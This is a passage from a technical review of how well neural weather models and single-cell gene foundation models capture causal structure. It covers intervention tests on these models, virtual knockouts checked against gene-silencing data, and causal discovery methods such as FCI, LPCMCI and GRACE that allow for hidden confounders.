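In the third test, Hakim and Masanam changed the pressure but not the wind, though the two normally go together. Away from the tropics, wind usually blows along lines of equal pressure, because the force towards low pressure balances the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation. They lowered the 500 hPa pressure level, about 5.5 km up, by 100 metres. After one hour, a wind of about 5 metres per second was blowing towards the low. After three hours it had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise. By six hours it was almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, and the low had weakened to 58 metres. On the equator, where the Coriolis effect vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

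The one-, three- and six-hour forecasts came from separately trained versions of Pangu-Weather. Three networks are unlikely to produce one consistent, physically correct sequence by accident.

### Why forecast skill is weaker evidence

A network can predict the weather well even if every arrow in its model graph points backward in time. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one network to predict the next day's weather and another of the same design to predict the previous day's. In rollouts, the first was skilful up to 9.1 days ahead and the second up to 6.5 days back. Every arrow in the second network's model graph runs from today's weather to yesterday's, so none can exist in the world graph.

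In ordinary test forecasts, wind and pressure usually change together, but a disturbance can change one without the other. Theory predicts how fast the response spreads, what shape it takes, which way it turns and how it depends on the season. A network with the wrong causal arrows could match all of these predictions only by luck.

The agreement in Hakim and Masanam's tests is only qualitative. They chose the tests themselves and did not run the same disturbances in a physics-based model. They also built the Pacific trough and the Atlantic low from statistical patterns in ERA5, the record used to train Pangu-Weather, so the training data included many similar storms.

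The hurricane result also has a second possible explanation. Dry air should stop a hurricane because condensing water vapour supplies its heat. But the network would also predict a weaker storm in dry air if it used humidity as a stand-in for a warm ocean, and the test cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### Disturbances that grow in the wrong way

Later tests have been less favourable. An Indiana University thesis, *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (2026), repeated and extended Hakim and Masanam's work with several popular models. It rates the models' responses from "qualitatively correct" to "physically implausible", depending on the test. All the models moved towards a balance of wind and pressure in the third test, but most produced at least one unrealistic feature in the tests of growing waves. In a repeat of the Pacific test, reported among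 preliminary workshop results on the page *ml group*, disturbances also grew in regions the experimenters had not disturbed.

The models failed more clearly when the disturbances were very small. In physics-based models, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow quickly around storms and then spread to larger scales, a process called the butterfly effect. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig reduced the usual uncertainty in the starting conditions to a thousandth of its size and ran six AI models from the same summer day. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth. In others the growth came from numerical noise, and for some models it depended on the type of processor. A causal graph drawn from responses to such small disturbances could therefore partly reflect the hardware the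 model ran on.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing growth to small, fast motion that the training data leave out. They tested this on a simulated system with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, representing small-scale motion. Networks trained only on widely spaced readings of the slow variables forecast them well, but tiny disturbances grew too slowly. When they trained the same type of network on all the variables at every step of the simulation, disturbances grew rapidly, as they should, but the forecast errors were about seven times as large.

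Pangu-Weather has the same trade-off. Its 24-hour version forecasts skilfully for 9.3 days and its one-hour version for only 2.0 days, but tiny disturbances grow much faster in the one-hour version. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't call this growth a true butterfly effect, partly because it wasn't always fastest where it was raining. Still, the version that forecast better responded less realistically, as with the simulated brain recordings.

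The problem may persist in newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, conclude that such models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale differences. But only one of the four models they ran, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with small enough differences at scales of about 400 km to test this, and those differences did not grow as expected.

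### Correcting one field and watching the others

In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) used a much larger intervention. They compared four models: FourCastNet V2, which represents the atmosphere as waves on a sphere; GraphCast, which passes information along a mesh of points; and Aurora and Prithvi WxC, which are large pretrained transformers.

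Each model ran freely for 30 days from 1 February 2023, long enough for its forecast to lose track of the actual weather. For the next 30 days, the researchers overwrote one field, such as temperature, with its recorded values every six hours and left the others to the model. Warm air takes up more space than cold air, so correct temperatures should lead to correct pressure-level heights, and these in turn to better winds. For each pair of fields, they calculated

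score = 100 × (error without correction − error with correction) / error without correction

A score of 100 means correcting one field removed all the error in the other, and a negative score means the error grew.

| Model | Average over all pairs | Improvement in east–west wind after correcting temperature | Improvement in temperature after correcting wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi WxC | 52.2% | 42.1% | 71.3% |
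| Aurora | 46.2% | 38.6% | 68.9% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 42.6% | 18.0% | 55.4% |
| GraphCast | 20.5% | 11% to 35%, depending on height | 27.7% |

The models differed most near the equator, where the balance between wind and pressure is weak. At 2°N and a height of about 5.5 km, correcting temperature reduced the error in east–west wind by about 52% in Aurora, 31% in Prithvi WxC and 6% in FourCastNet, but increased it by 8.5% in GraphCast.

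The ranking comes from one run of each experiment, so the gap between Aurora and FourCastNet may not be meaningful. GraphCast's low score is harder to dismiss because it did badly in the tropics with both temperature and wind corrections, but its uncorrected forecast was already deteriorating quickly by day 40. Prithvi WxC was trained on a different weather record, MERRA-2, and the researchers used that record to correct it. The comparison also had no physics-based model to show what a good score would be.

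Even a high score doesn't establish that one field physically affects the other. For the two rivers with unmeasured rain, the same procedure would give the predictor the first river's true readings and cut its error variance for the second from 1.25 to 0.45, a 40% reduction in typical error. That is slightly better than Aurora's score for temperature and wind, although no water passes between the rivers.

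The score is better suited to the question that inspired the study, which is whether a history of temperature readings can be used to infer the wind at all latitudes. Jule Charney, Milton Halem and Robert Jastrow proposed in 1969 that it could. Aurora and Prithvi WxC could infer the wind this way even near the equator, whether they had learned a physical effect or only a reliable correlation.

### Inputs unlike the training data

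GraphCast's temperature scores come from a second attempt. In the first, Diggikar and colleagues overwrote temperature at all 37 levels, and the forecast collapsed. By day 60, the wind near the South Pole had reached almost 1,900 metres per second, several times the speed of sound. Errors in wind and height were about three times as large as without correction. When they left out the top 11 levels, the forecast no longer collapsed and the wind forecasts improved at every level they checked, although the height forecasts still got worse at several levels.

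All the temperatures they inserted were correct, but GraphCast received them together with winds that had drifted for a month, a combination unlike anything in its training data. Diggikar and colleagues do not know the exact cause, but they suspect that the network fails to damp disturbances near the pole, where its mapping from grid to mesh is poor. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) found another collapse that began near the top of the atmosphere, in NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network. The neural network amplified small disturbances there.

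A believable forecast from an unrealistic input is harder to interpret than a forecast that breaks down. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) reports that the network produced coherent forecasts even from incoherent starting conditions. That may help forecasters with imperfect data, but it suggests that the network shifts unusual inputs towards the kind of weather it was trained on. Ullrich and colleagues started a network of the same type from an atmosphere that was uniform around each circle of latitude, and the outlines of continents and mountains soon appeared in the forecast. If Pangu-Weather has a similar tendency, some of the realistic storms in Hakim and Masanam's tests may come more from the training data than from the disturbance.

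Such inputs also help explain why FourCastNet and GraphCast, both trained on ERA5, respond so differently to corrected temperatures. Without independent variation in the data, the response depends partly on each network's design. For example, *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) identified an internal feature in GraphCast that is tied to fixed points on the mesh, whatever the weather. Removing it increased the error in 48-hour height forecasts by 19%, so the model's skill depends partly on a feature with no obvious counterpart in the atmosphere.

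Running the same disturbance in a physics-based model would help separate physical responses from artifacts of the network. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes such a check. It finds fast-growing disturbances in the AI model FuXi and adds them to the starting conditions of WRF, a physics-based model. Such checks are harder for very unusual inputs. Hakim and Masanam point out that a physics-based model probably could not run their third test without modification, because the mismatch between wind and pressure would set off rapid oscillations that are hard to resolve.

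## Gene networks read from cell models and checked against gene silencing

Cell biologists can check a network's causal arrows by silencing a gene in living cells and measuring which other genes respond, a kind of test meteorologists cannot run on the real atmosphere. One public data set covers about 2,000 silenced genes in more than 640,000 cells. Researchers can use these measurements to check the gene networks they read from trained models.

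### Virtual knockout

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and sequencing can count the RNA copies of thousands of genes in a single cell. A *single-cell foundation model* is a large network trained on such counts, usually from millions of cells, to fill in hidden values. *TEDDY* (Chevalier, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used 116 million human and mouse cells and hid 15% of each cell's genes. The main version, TEDDY-G, receives a cell's active genes, ordered from most to least active, and predicts the gene in each hidden position.

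In a *virtual knockout*, researchers delete one gene from the input, or set it to zero, and run the trained network again. They then compare each remaining gene's representation, the list of numbers the network computes for it, before and after. *CellxPert* (2026) describes the usual measure, cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. A low similarity shows that a gene's representation changed, but not whether the gene would become more or less active.

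A virtual knockout is an intervention on the model's input. The resulting shifts in the model's representations, rather than changes in forecasts, define the model graph. If the model takes a ranked list of genes as input, removing one gene also moves every less active gene up a place, so the intervention isn't confined to that gene.

The training data also have no time order, since sequencing records each cell only once. If gene A activates gene B, each helps the network reconstruct the other. Removing B from the input can therefore change the network's prediction of A, even though silencing B in a real cell would not affect A. Forecasters that use present values have the same difficulty telling cause from effect.

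*CRISPR interference* (CRISPRi) silences the gene in real cells. A guide molecule leads a blocking protein to one gene, and the cell then makes much less RNA from it. Researchers sequence these cells and compare them with control cells, whose guides target no gene. The silencing is partial, which *MapPFN* (2026) calls a "soft knockdown", whereas a virtual knockout removes the gene completely. The measured response also includes indirect effects through other genes, so CRISPRi tests total influence, not only direct arrows.

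### One regulator in heart cells

The most favourable result concerns GATA4, a gene whose protein controls other genes in the heart. Chevalier and colleagues selected 236 fetal heart muscle cells in which GATA4 was active, set GATA4 to zero in the model's input and measured how much the representations of the other genes changed. They used published labels to sort these genes into direct targets of GATA4, indirect targets, and housekeeping genes, which cells need for basic upkeep.

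If the model graph matches the biology, direct targets should move most and housekeeping genes least. For each cell, the researchers averaged the similarities within each group. They then used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired values by rank, to check whether the groups came in the expected order across cells. They did the same with four other models. These are the p-values, where a small value supports the expected order:

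| Model | Direct targets move more than housekeeping genes | Indirect targets move more than housekeeping genes | Direct targets move more than indirect targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEDDY-G | 9 × 10⁻²⁵ | 6 × 10⁻²² | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Geneformer, 12 layers | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 |
| Geneformer, base | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.98 |
| Nicheformer | 0.72 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 |
| scGPT | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

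Only TEDDY-G produced the whole expected order. In the other models, indirect targets tended to move more than direct ones, which is why their values in the last column are near 1.

TEDDY-G's tiny p-values show that the order was consistent from cell to cell, but not how large the differences were. They don't show whether the order would hold for other genes, because all 236 cells share the same gene lists. The result also comes from only one regulator, GATA4.

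Chevalier and colleagues conclude that in this case TEDDY-G goes beyond *co-expression*, the tendency of some genes to be active in the same cells, but their test does not rule out co-expression as an explanation. GATA4 and many of its targets are typical of heart cells, and the researchers also trained TEDDY to predict each cell's tissue and type. Removing GATA4 may make the input look less like a heart cell, which would shift heart genes in general. A stricter test would compare GATA4's targets with genes that are equally co-expressed with it but not regulated by it.

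### A gene's variance as a baseline

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used hundreds of real gene-silencing experiments, mostly analysing K562, a leukaemia cell line. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov scored the possible edges to other genes, either by Geneformer's attention weights or by the correlation between the two genes in control cells, and then checked whether the genes that responded had the highest scores.

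The measure is again AUROC, here the probability that a responding gene outscores a non-responding one. Correlation scored 0.70 on 151 silenced genes, and attention also scored 0.70 on a larger set of 280. Kendiukhov then ignored the edges and ranked the genes by how much their activity varied. This ranking scored 0.88 on the 151 silenced genes.

A gene's variance is the same whichever other gene the experimenters silence, so a graph drawn from the variance ranking would give every gene arrows to the same targets. The ranking therefore contains no information about which gene regulates which. It probably scores well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. The definition of a response may also raise its score, since a gene had to change by a minimum amount to count, and genes that hardly vary rarely change that much.

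Kendiukhov repeated the comparison in RPE1, a retinal cell line. The combined rows below come from models fitted to each gene's average activity, its variance, and the share of cells in which sequencing detected none of its RNA.

| Basis for predicting which genes respond | AUROC in K562 | AUROC in RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the silenced gene | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Attention to or from the silenced gene | 0.70 | 0.75 |
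| Variance alone | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Three gene properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Three gene properties and attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

Adding attention to the three properties changed the AUROC by less than 0.001 in both cell lines. In K562, silencing a gene typically changed about 56 of 1,999 genes. On average, a responding gene would rank below about 575 non-responding genes with an AUROC of 0.70, and below about 200 with an AUROC of 0.895.

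Attention beat correlation in RPE1 mostly because it was associated with general properties of the genes. Kendiukhov tested this by matching each responding gene with five non-responding genes that had similar values for the three properties. Attention's score then fell to 0.57 and correlation's to 0.56. In K562, attention still scored 0.61 after matching, so it may carry a little information about specific pairs.

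Kendiukhov points out that the study has no decisive positive control, meaning a method already known to recover true gene-to-gene regulation under these conditions. Without one, the edges' weak results could partly reflect a flaw in the test. The variance result is less open to this objection, because an edge score of 0.70 is no evidence of regulation when a ranking without edges reaches 0.88. *PertEval-scFM* likewise reports that cell models' representations, used without further training, predicted the effects of disturbing genes only slightly better than simple baselines.

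### Edges traced inside the network

Kendiukhov's *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) describes interventions on the internal activity of Geneformer and scGPT. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, first represented each layer's activity as a few thousand features, many of which match a recognisable process such as DNA repair. Kendiukhov then switched off one feature at a time and recorded which features changed in later layers. This produced 96,892 edges across four experiments.

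Many of these edges look biologically sensible. In the main Geneformer experiment, 53% of the edges between annotated features joined features that shared an annotation in biological databases. For example, switching off a DNA repair feature weakened later features for cell division, which fits the fact that damaged cells stop dividing.

To compare the edges with CRISPRi data, Kendiukhov converted them into gene pairs using the ten leading genes of each feature. A genome-scale screen in K562 covered 599 of the source genes and 282,250 pairs. The predicted sign was right for 56.4% of these pairs. Predicted and measured effect sizes had a rank correlation of only 0.038. For 36 of the 599 silenced genes (6.0%), the predicted targets contained significantly more responding genes than expected, at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 30 such genes.

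Even the 56.4% may overstate how informative the edges are. In the main experiment, 80% of the edges were negative, meaning that switching off one feature weakened the other. If 80% of the gene predictions and 60% of the real changes were decreases, the two would match in sign 56% of the time by chance.

Translating the features into genes could also have lost information. A link between two features with ten leading genes each becomes up to 100 gene pairs, but a correct link between two processes doesn't imply that every gene in one controls every gene in the other. Kendiukhov also notes that the gene lists are based on co-expression.

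The attention study also included interventions inside the model. Geneformer has 324 attention heads, the units that compute attention weights. Switching off the 50 heads whose weights best matched a database of known regulation did not significantly reduce the score for predicting responses. Switching off 20 random heads reduced it slightly, from 0.704 to 0.697. The heads that best matched known regulation were therefore not especially important for the predictions.

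Of the results so far, only the GATA4 test changes a gene in the input, so only it yields a model graph in the sense used here. The AUROC of 0.70 comes from attention weights, which are a poor guide to a deep network because its layers mix information from different inputs. The 56.4% and 0.038 come from changes inside the network. These three figures are evidence against inferring gene regulation from attention or internal features, but a virtual knockout could in principle do better. *Evaluating Foundation Models for In-Silico Perturbation* compares predictions from virtual perturbations with laboratory data and calls the evaluation of such predictions underexplored.

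### Cell state as a hidden common cause

Cells differ in type, stage of division and which proteins are active, and each of these can change the expression of many genes at once. Sequencing counts RNA and does not record these states directly, so they are obvious candidates for hidden common causes.

Suppose half the training cells are heart cells. Genes X and Y each have an average activity of +1 in heart cells and −1 in the others, in standardised units. Within each type, they vary independently with variance 0.25. Across all cells, X and Y each have variance 1.25 and their covariance is 1, so the best linear reconstruction of Y from X has a weight of 0.8, the same as for the two rivers. Within either type, the correct weight is 0, and silencing X in a real heart cell would not affect Y.

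But real models receive thousands of genes, and many of them indicate the cell type. If the input contains 100 genes like X, they together indicate the cell type almost perfectly, and the best linear reconstruction of Y gives each a weight of about 0.01. Cell type should therefore create many weak spurious edges rather than a few strong ones. These can still ruin a ranking if the true effects are also weak.

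A virtual knockout of a single gene would also reveal little about the influence of such a group. Yesiloglu, Mostafa and colleagues (2026), in *A vision foundation model for single-cell biology via spatial gene cartography*, arrange each cell's genes as an image and can mask a block of 64 co-expressed genes at once. Masking the block captures the genes' joint effect on the network but doesn't show which of the 64 matter.

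Cell type alone cannot explain Kendiukhov's results. The correlations came from control cells of the K562 line, which are all of one type, and predicted responses no better than the attention of a network trained on many tissues. Other tests of cell type gave mixed results. In brain tissue, scoring edges separately within groups of similar cells improved agreement with a database of known regulation by up to 1.85 times. In kidney tissue, edges based on correlation agreed better with the database when the sample had a greater mix of cells.

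The cell cycle is a more plausible common cause within one cell line. Cells in a dish are at different stages of division, and each stage has its own set of active genes. Two genes that peak at the same stage will be correlated even if neither affects the other. As with cell type, many genes in the input indicate the stage, which should limit the strength of each spurious edge.

Unmeasured protein activity can create false edges and hide true ones. A cell can activate a regulator protein by modifying it chemically, without making more of its RNA. The RNA counts of the regulator's targets then rise together, so a neural network may learn false edges among the targets. The regulator's own RNA count hardly changes and is of little use for reconstructing the targets' counts, so the network may miss the true edges from the regulator to its targets. Silencing the regulator's gene would still affect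 the targets, because the cell would eventually run short of the protein.

Noise, indirect effects and insufficient training could also weaken a graph. Single-cell counts are noisy, and the K562 screen has only about 300 cells per silenced gene. CRISPRi also measures cells after the effects have had time to spread, so a method that found only direct targets would appear to miss many genes. But even against known direct targets in RPE1, attention edges had an AUROC of only 0.56.

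### A synthetic network with every gene measured

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, avoided the problem of unrecorded cell states by simulating the cells. They used a network of 128 genes, each with ten regulators, in two kinds of cell, and half of the arrows were rewired in the second kind. The simulator has no cell cycle or hidden proteins, and the data include a count for every gene.

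They trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million undisturbed cells to reconstruct hidden genes. They then connected it to a second network, STATE, and trained the pair on 5 million more undisturbed cells and 1 million cells in which the simulator had pushed one gene up or down. For the disturbed cells, the combined network also received a label naming the gene.

The researchers masked each gene's value in the input in turn and recorded how the predicted activity of the other genes changed. As a chance baseline, they compared the results with 999 random networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing arrows. The results matched the true network little better than the random ones. Masking barely recovered the direct arrows and recovered neither their signs nor the total effects.

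A backward-propagated relevance score, like the one Wang and colleagues used for time series, did modestly better. It matched the direct arrows more closely than any of the random networks did (p = 0.001), but it also did not recover signs or total effects.

Virtual knockouts failed even in a simulator without hidden cell states, so hidden states cannot be the only reason they fail. Neither indirect effects nor a lack of data explains the failure, because masking matched neither the direct effects nor the total effects, and there were millions of cells for only 128 genes.

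Noise may have contributed, because the counts reflect each gene's underlying activity imperfectly, even when that gene is a measured common cause. But a simple comparison of disturbed and undisturbed cells recovered far more of the true network, so the counts still contained usable information about it.

Insufficient training could still explain the result. The combined network's typical error over all genes was 0.855, worse than the 0.606 from always predicting the average disturbed cell. The network did better than this baseline on the 20 genes that changed most, and its relevance scores recovered more known regulation as training went on.

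Undisturbed cells may also contain too little information about causal direction. In this linear simulation, an unlimited sample of one kind of cell would provide each gene's average underlying activity and 8,256 variances and covariances. The gene network has 16,384 possible coefficients, one for each ordered pair of genes, including each gene's effect on itself, so many networks fit the same undisturbed cells. Knowing that each gene has only ten regulators would narrow the choice, but training a neural network to fill in hidden values does not select for the sparsest explanation.

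The combined network's design also helps explain the weak result. In the second stage of training, the label identified the disturbed gene, so the network could make its predictions largely without learning how that gene's ordinary activity affects the others. When the researchers removed the label instead of masking the gene, the changes in the predictions matched the true gene network much better. The simulator determined which gene was disturbed, so the label, unlike the gene's ordinary activity, had no common cause with the other genes.

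### Cells with genes switched off at random

*Predicting cell-specific gene expression profile and knockout impact through deep learning* (He, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports much better virtual knockouts from a smaller network. The network takes only a list of the genes active in a cell and predicts how active each one is. Deleting a gene from the list simulates knocking it out. In simulations with 100 genes, the predicted and true sizes of the knockouts' impacts had a rank correlation between 0.915 and 0.97.

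The researchers describe the training cells as unperturbed, but each simulated cell had random knockouts: a random fifth of its genes, about 20, started at zero and stayed there. Observing that a gene was off was therefore equivalent to switching it off, just as observing a CO₂ level was equivalent to setting it in Clark and colleagues' randomised climate simulations. In real cells, genes are switched off for reasons, such as cell type or stage of division, that also affect other genes.

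He and colleagues also tested the method on CRISPRi data, where predicted and measured impacts correlated at 0.925 in K562 and 0.954 in RPE1. The network seems to have received lists of the genes active after silencing. Such a list already contains part of the response, so the high correlations do not show that the network could have predicted that response from control cells. When the researchers trained the network on RPE1 and tested it on K562, the correlation was only 0.15.

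Real silencing experiments can supply some of the variation that ordinary cells lack. *Closing the loop* (2025) adds their results to the training of an existing cell model. In tests on T cells, a type of immune cell, this raised the share of the model's positive predictions that were correct.

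## Methods that allow for hidden causes

Researchers often know that their records omit a common cause, and ignoring it can make the inferred causal graph less accurate. When Yi and colleagues added hidden common causes to Lorenz-96 data, the AUROC of PCMCI, which assumes that there are none, fell from 0.78 to 0.61. Methods that drop the assumption of causal sufficiency involve a trade-off: the oldest, for example, does not give a definite answer for every pair of variables.

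### Graphs with undetermined edges

*Fast Causal Inference* (FCI), which dates from 1995, begins with an edge between every pair of variables. For each pair, it looks for a set of other variables that makes the two statistically independent once the analysis accounts for that set. If it finds one, it deletes the edge. It then applies rules that put marks on the ends of the remaining edges. An arrowhead at a variable means that this variable does not cause the one at the other end, as *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018) explains. The main results are:

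- A → B: A causes B, perhaps through other variables.
- A ↔ B: neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause.
- A ∘→ B: B does not cause A, but the data leave open whether A causes B or only shares a hidden cause with it.

FCI can detect the hidden rain behind the two rivers if it also has records from two dams. Let X be the level of the first river and Y the level of the second an hour later, so that both contain the same rain, Z. Let A and B be the amounts of water that the operators release into the first and second river:

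- X = A + Z + e
- Y = B + Z + u

A, B and Z are independent with variance 1, e and u are noise with variance 0.25, and nobody records Z. The four measured variables have these correlations:

| Pair | Correlation | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | Deleted |
| A and Y | 0 | Deleted |
| B and X | 0 | Deleted |
| A and X | 0.67 | Kept |
| B and Y | 0.67 | Kept |
| X and Y | 0.44 (0.80 after accounting for A and B) | Kept |

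The remaining edges form the chain A – X – Y – B. If the first river fed the second, water released at A would reach Y, so A and Y would be correlated. They are not, so X does not cause Y. Similarly, B and X are uncorrelated, so Y does not cause X. The two rivers are still correlated, so they must share a hidden cause, and FCI returns A ∘→ X ↔ Y ←∘ B. This argument assumes faithfulness, since a second path could in principle exactly cancel the effect of A on Y.

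A forecaster trained on the same four variables would give a less accurate model graph. Its best prediction of Y is B + 0.8X − 0.8A, because X − A is a noisy measurement of the rain. The model graph therefore has spurious edges from X to Y and from A to Y, even though A and Y are uncorrelated.

The circles at A and B are undetermined marks. We can't tell from the records alone whether releases raise the river or whether something else drives both, though the dam's engineers would know. FCI can sometimes answer such a question. If a gauge V further down the first river depends only on X and noise, accounting for X makes A and V independent. X must then be passing on the effect of A, so FCI draws X → V.

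Without the dams, the hidden cause cannot be detected. In the original example of two rivers with memoryless rain, the four variables are again the latest and previous readings of each gauge. The only correlated pair is the first river's previous reading and the second river's latest one. Time order rules out an effect of the later reading on the earlier one, but the data cannot determine anything more about the link, so the result is X ∘→ Y. The circle correctly leaves open whether rain or a connecting channel is responsible.

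More data would not remove the circle. *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016) cites a proof that FCI's full set of ten rules is complete, meaning that with perfect independence tests, FCI finds every mark that the independences determine.

### Time series with a memory

In a time series, a river's own past level can serve the same purpose as the dam. Suppose each river keeps 90% of its previous level, and fresh, unrecorded rain raises both at once. The first river's previous level affects its present level, but it doesn't help predict the second river's present level once the analysis accounts for the second river's previous level. The first river's present level therefore cannot be a cause of the second's, and by symmetry the second's cannot be a cause of the first's.

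Gerhardus and Runge (2020), in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*, use a similar example to show why FCI often fails on such data. Strong memory makes each series vary a lot on its own, so the shared signal is comparatively small. A test may then miss that signal and delete a true edge. Their method, LPCMCI, identifies some likely causes early, typically each series' own past, and accounts for them in all later tests. In simulations with strong memory, it recovered many more edge marks than a version of FCI adapted to time series, especially for links within a single time step.

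Gerhardus and Runge also tested LPCMCI on real rivers in Bavaria, using daily flows from 2017 to 2019. The Iller joins the Danube upstream of the gauge at Dillingen, and its water arrives within about a day. The Isar joins downstream of the gauge. A correct graph should therefore have an arrow from the Iller to the Danube, and weather could connect the Isar with either river. LPCMCI found the arrow from the Iller in four of five settings and a two-headed edge between the Iller and the Isar in all five. But in the two settings with the most preliminary rounds, it also drew an arrow from the Isar to the Danube at Dillingen, which would require water to flow upstream. Gerhardus and Runge note that extreme flows after heavy rain probably violate the method's assumption that the process stays the same over time.

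Hidden causes that persist over time are harder to handle. If the rain persists from hour to hour and each gauge measures it with noise, every reading remains correlated with every other, whichever other readings the analysis controls for. FCI and LPCMCI then cannot delete any edge. Their orientation rules depend on deleted edges, so every mark remains a circle, meaning undetermined, except for the arrowheads that follow from time order.

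Benchmarks tend to score such answers too low. In *LUCID*, Fesanghary (2026) tested LPCMCI on nine kinds of simulated data with hidden causes. LPCMCI found 67% of the true edges, but only 23% of the edges it reported were true. Its F1 score was 0.355, slightly below the 0.376 of PCMCI+, which assumes causal sufficiency. These scores count A ∘→ B as a claim that A causes B, which Fesanghary warns discards information. Under that rule, the correct answer for the two rivers without dams would count as a false edge.

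The scores also vary with the data. *Temporal Latent Variable Structural Causal Model for Causal Discovery under External Interferences* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for LPCMCI on simulated brain scans with one hidden variable, where 39% of the edges it drew were true but it found only 23% of the true edges. Wang and colleagues' combination of LPCMCI with a transformer would have the same difficulties.

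### Reconstructing the missing series

Another approach is to estimate the hidden variable and use it as an input. *Amortized Causal Discovery*, the 2020 method of Löwe and colleagues, trains on many recordings of systems that have different causal graphs but obey the same physical laws. One network infers a graph from each recording, and a second uses the graph to predict the next time step. To allow for a hidden series, the first network also estimates its value at every time step, and the second uses these estimates as it would measured data.

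They tested this on simulations of five particles, some of which pull others with springs, and hid one particle from the network. These are the AUROC scores for the recovered graphs:

| Treatment of the hidden particle | Ordinary particle | Particle that affects all the others and is unaffected by them |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.946 | 0.829 |
| Replaced by the average of the visible particles | 0.951 | 0.853 |
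| Estimated by the network | 0.979 | 1.0 |
| Not hidden | 0.99 | 1.0 |

The method recovered the graph almost as well as it would have with every particle visible, but it recovered the hidden path much less accurately. In the second test, the squared error of the estimated path was 0.137, compared with 0.036 for averaging the visible particles. A signal that has the right effect on the other particles may be enough for the second network, even if it distorts the true path.

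The training set makes this possible. It contained 50,000 simulations with the same kind of springs, so the network could learn how one particle pulls another and attribute any unexplained motion to the hidden one. The researchers also specified how many particles were hidden and that these behave like visible ones. A single recording of two rivers provides no comparable information. Löwe and colleagues say that their method may not identify the hidden cause and that the resulting graph may still differ from the true one.

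A hidden cause that affects many series at once can be detected even without such training, because the series have a large shared component. Fesanghary's own method, LUCID, checks for such a component. If it finds one, it reduces the component's influence before looking for links within a time step, and it leaves delayed links as the underlying search found them. Otherwise, it filters the delayed links with a Granger-style test. The arrow between the two rivers would pass this test, so LUCID would not remove it. Over ten kinds of data, LUCID's F1 score was 0.601, compared with 0.411 for the best existing method.

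### Links that change when the system is disturbed

Data from several settings can help if something disturbs the real links in some of them. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* presents a method called GRACE for cases where nobody knows which settings, or which links, were disturbed. In a linear system, the fitted weight of an edge in setting k is

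fitted weight = true weight + contribution of hidden causes + change in setting k

Suppose five valleys each have the two rivers with hidden rain, and a canal that carries water from the first river to a reservoir. In every valley, the canal's true weight is 0.5 and the spurious weight between the rivers is 0.8, so we can't tell from stability alone which one is real. If engineers in one valley nearly close the canal, its weight there falls to 0.05, but the spurious weight stays at 0.8.

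GRACE fits one set of weights shared across settings, a few exceptions for each setting, and a set of estimated hidden variables. Its theorem covers an edge that is disturbed in at least one but fewer than half of the settings. If the edge is never disturbed, there is nothing to compare, and if it is disturbed in half or more of the settings, the method may treat the disturbed state as the normal one. In a test with five settings and the same weights as the canal, GRACE estimated the shared weight at 0.49 with one disturbed setting and 0.36 with two, but only 0.07 with three.

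The change must also exceed a threshold set by the penalty on exceptions. This threshold is λN/(N − q), where N is the number of settings, q is the number of disturbed settings and λ is the strength of the penalty. If one setting in five is disturbed, the threshold is 1.25λ.

These are the AUROC scores of GRACE, the best of the nine other methods in the comparison, and LPCMCI:

| Data | GRACE | Best other method | LPCMCI |
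|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Simulated, nonlinear | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Chemical plant, normal operation | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Chemical plant, with faults | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| German rivers, with a shared upstream gauge removed | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| German rivers in flood | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The perfect scores come from small systems of five measured variables, generated by the kind of process that GRACE assumes. The plant and river results are more encouraging, but the faults and floods were not controlled interventions. GRACE also did well on the plant in normal operation, without the disturbance that the theorem requires, so its estimates of the hidden variables must have contributed to that result.

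The theorem assumes that hidden causes contribute the same amount in every setting, but the paper acknowledges that a disturbance can change this contribution even if the hidden pathway stays fixed. In the valleys, suppose one dam operator releases water into the first river at random, with variance 1, and keeps no record. The spurious weight in that valley falls from 0.80 to 1/2.25, or 0.44, and GRACE could wrongly infer from this change that the rivers are causally linked. If the operator had recorded the releases, FCI could reach the correct answer from that valley's data alone. Clark and colleagues likewise knew how they had randomised carbon dioxide in their climate simulations, so they did not have to infer this from changing weights.

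### Merging variables

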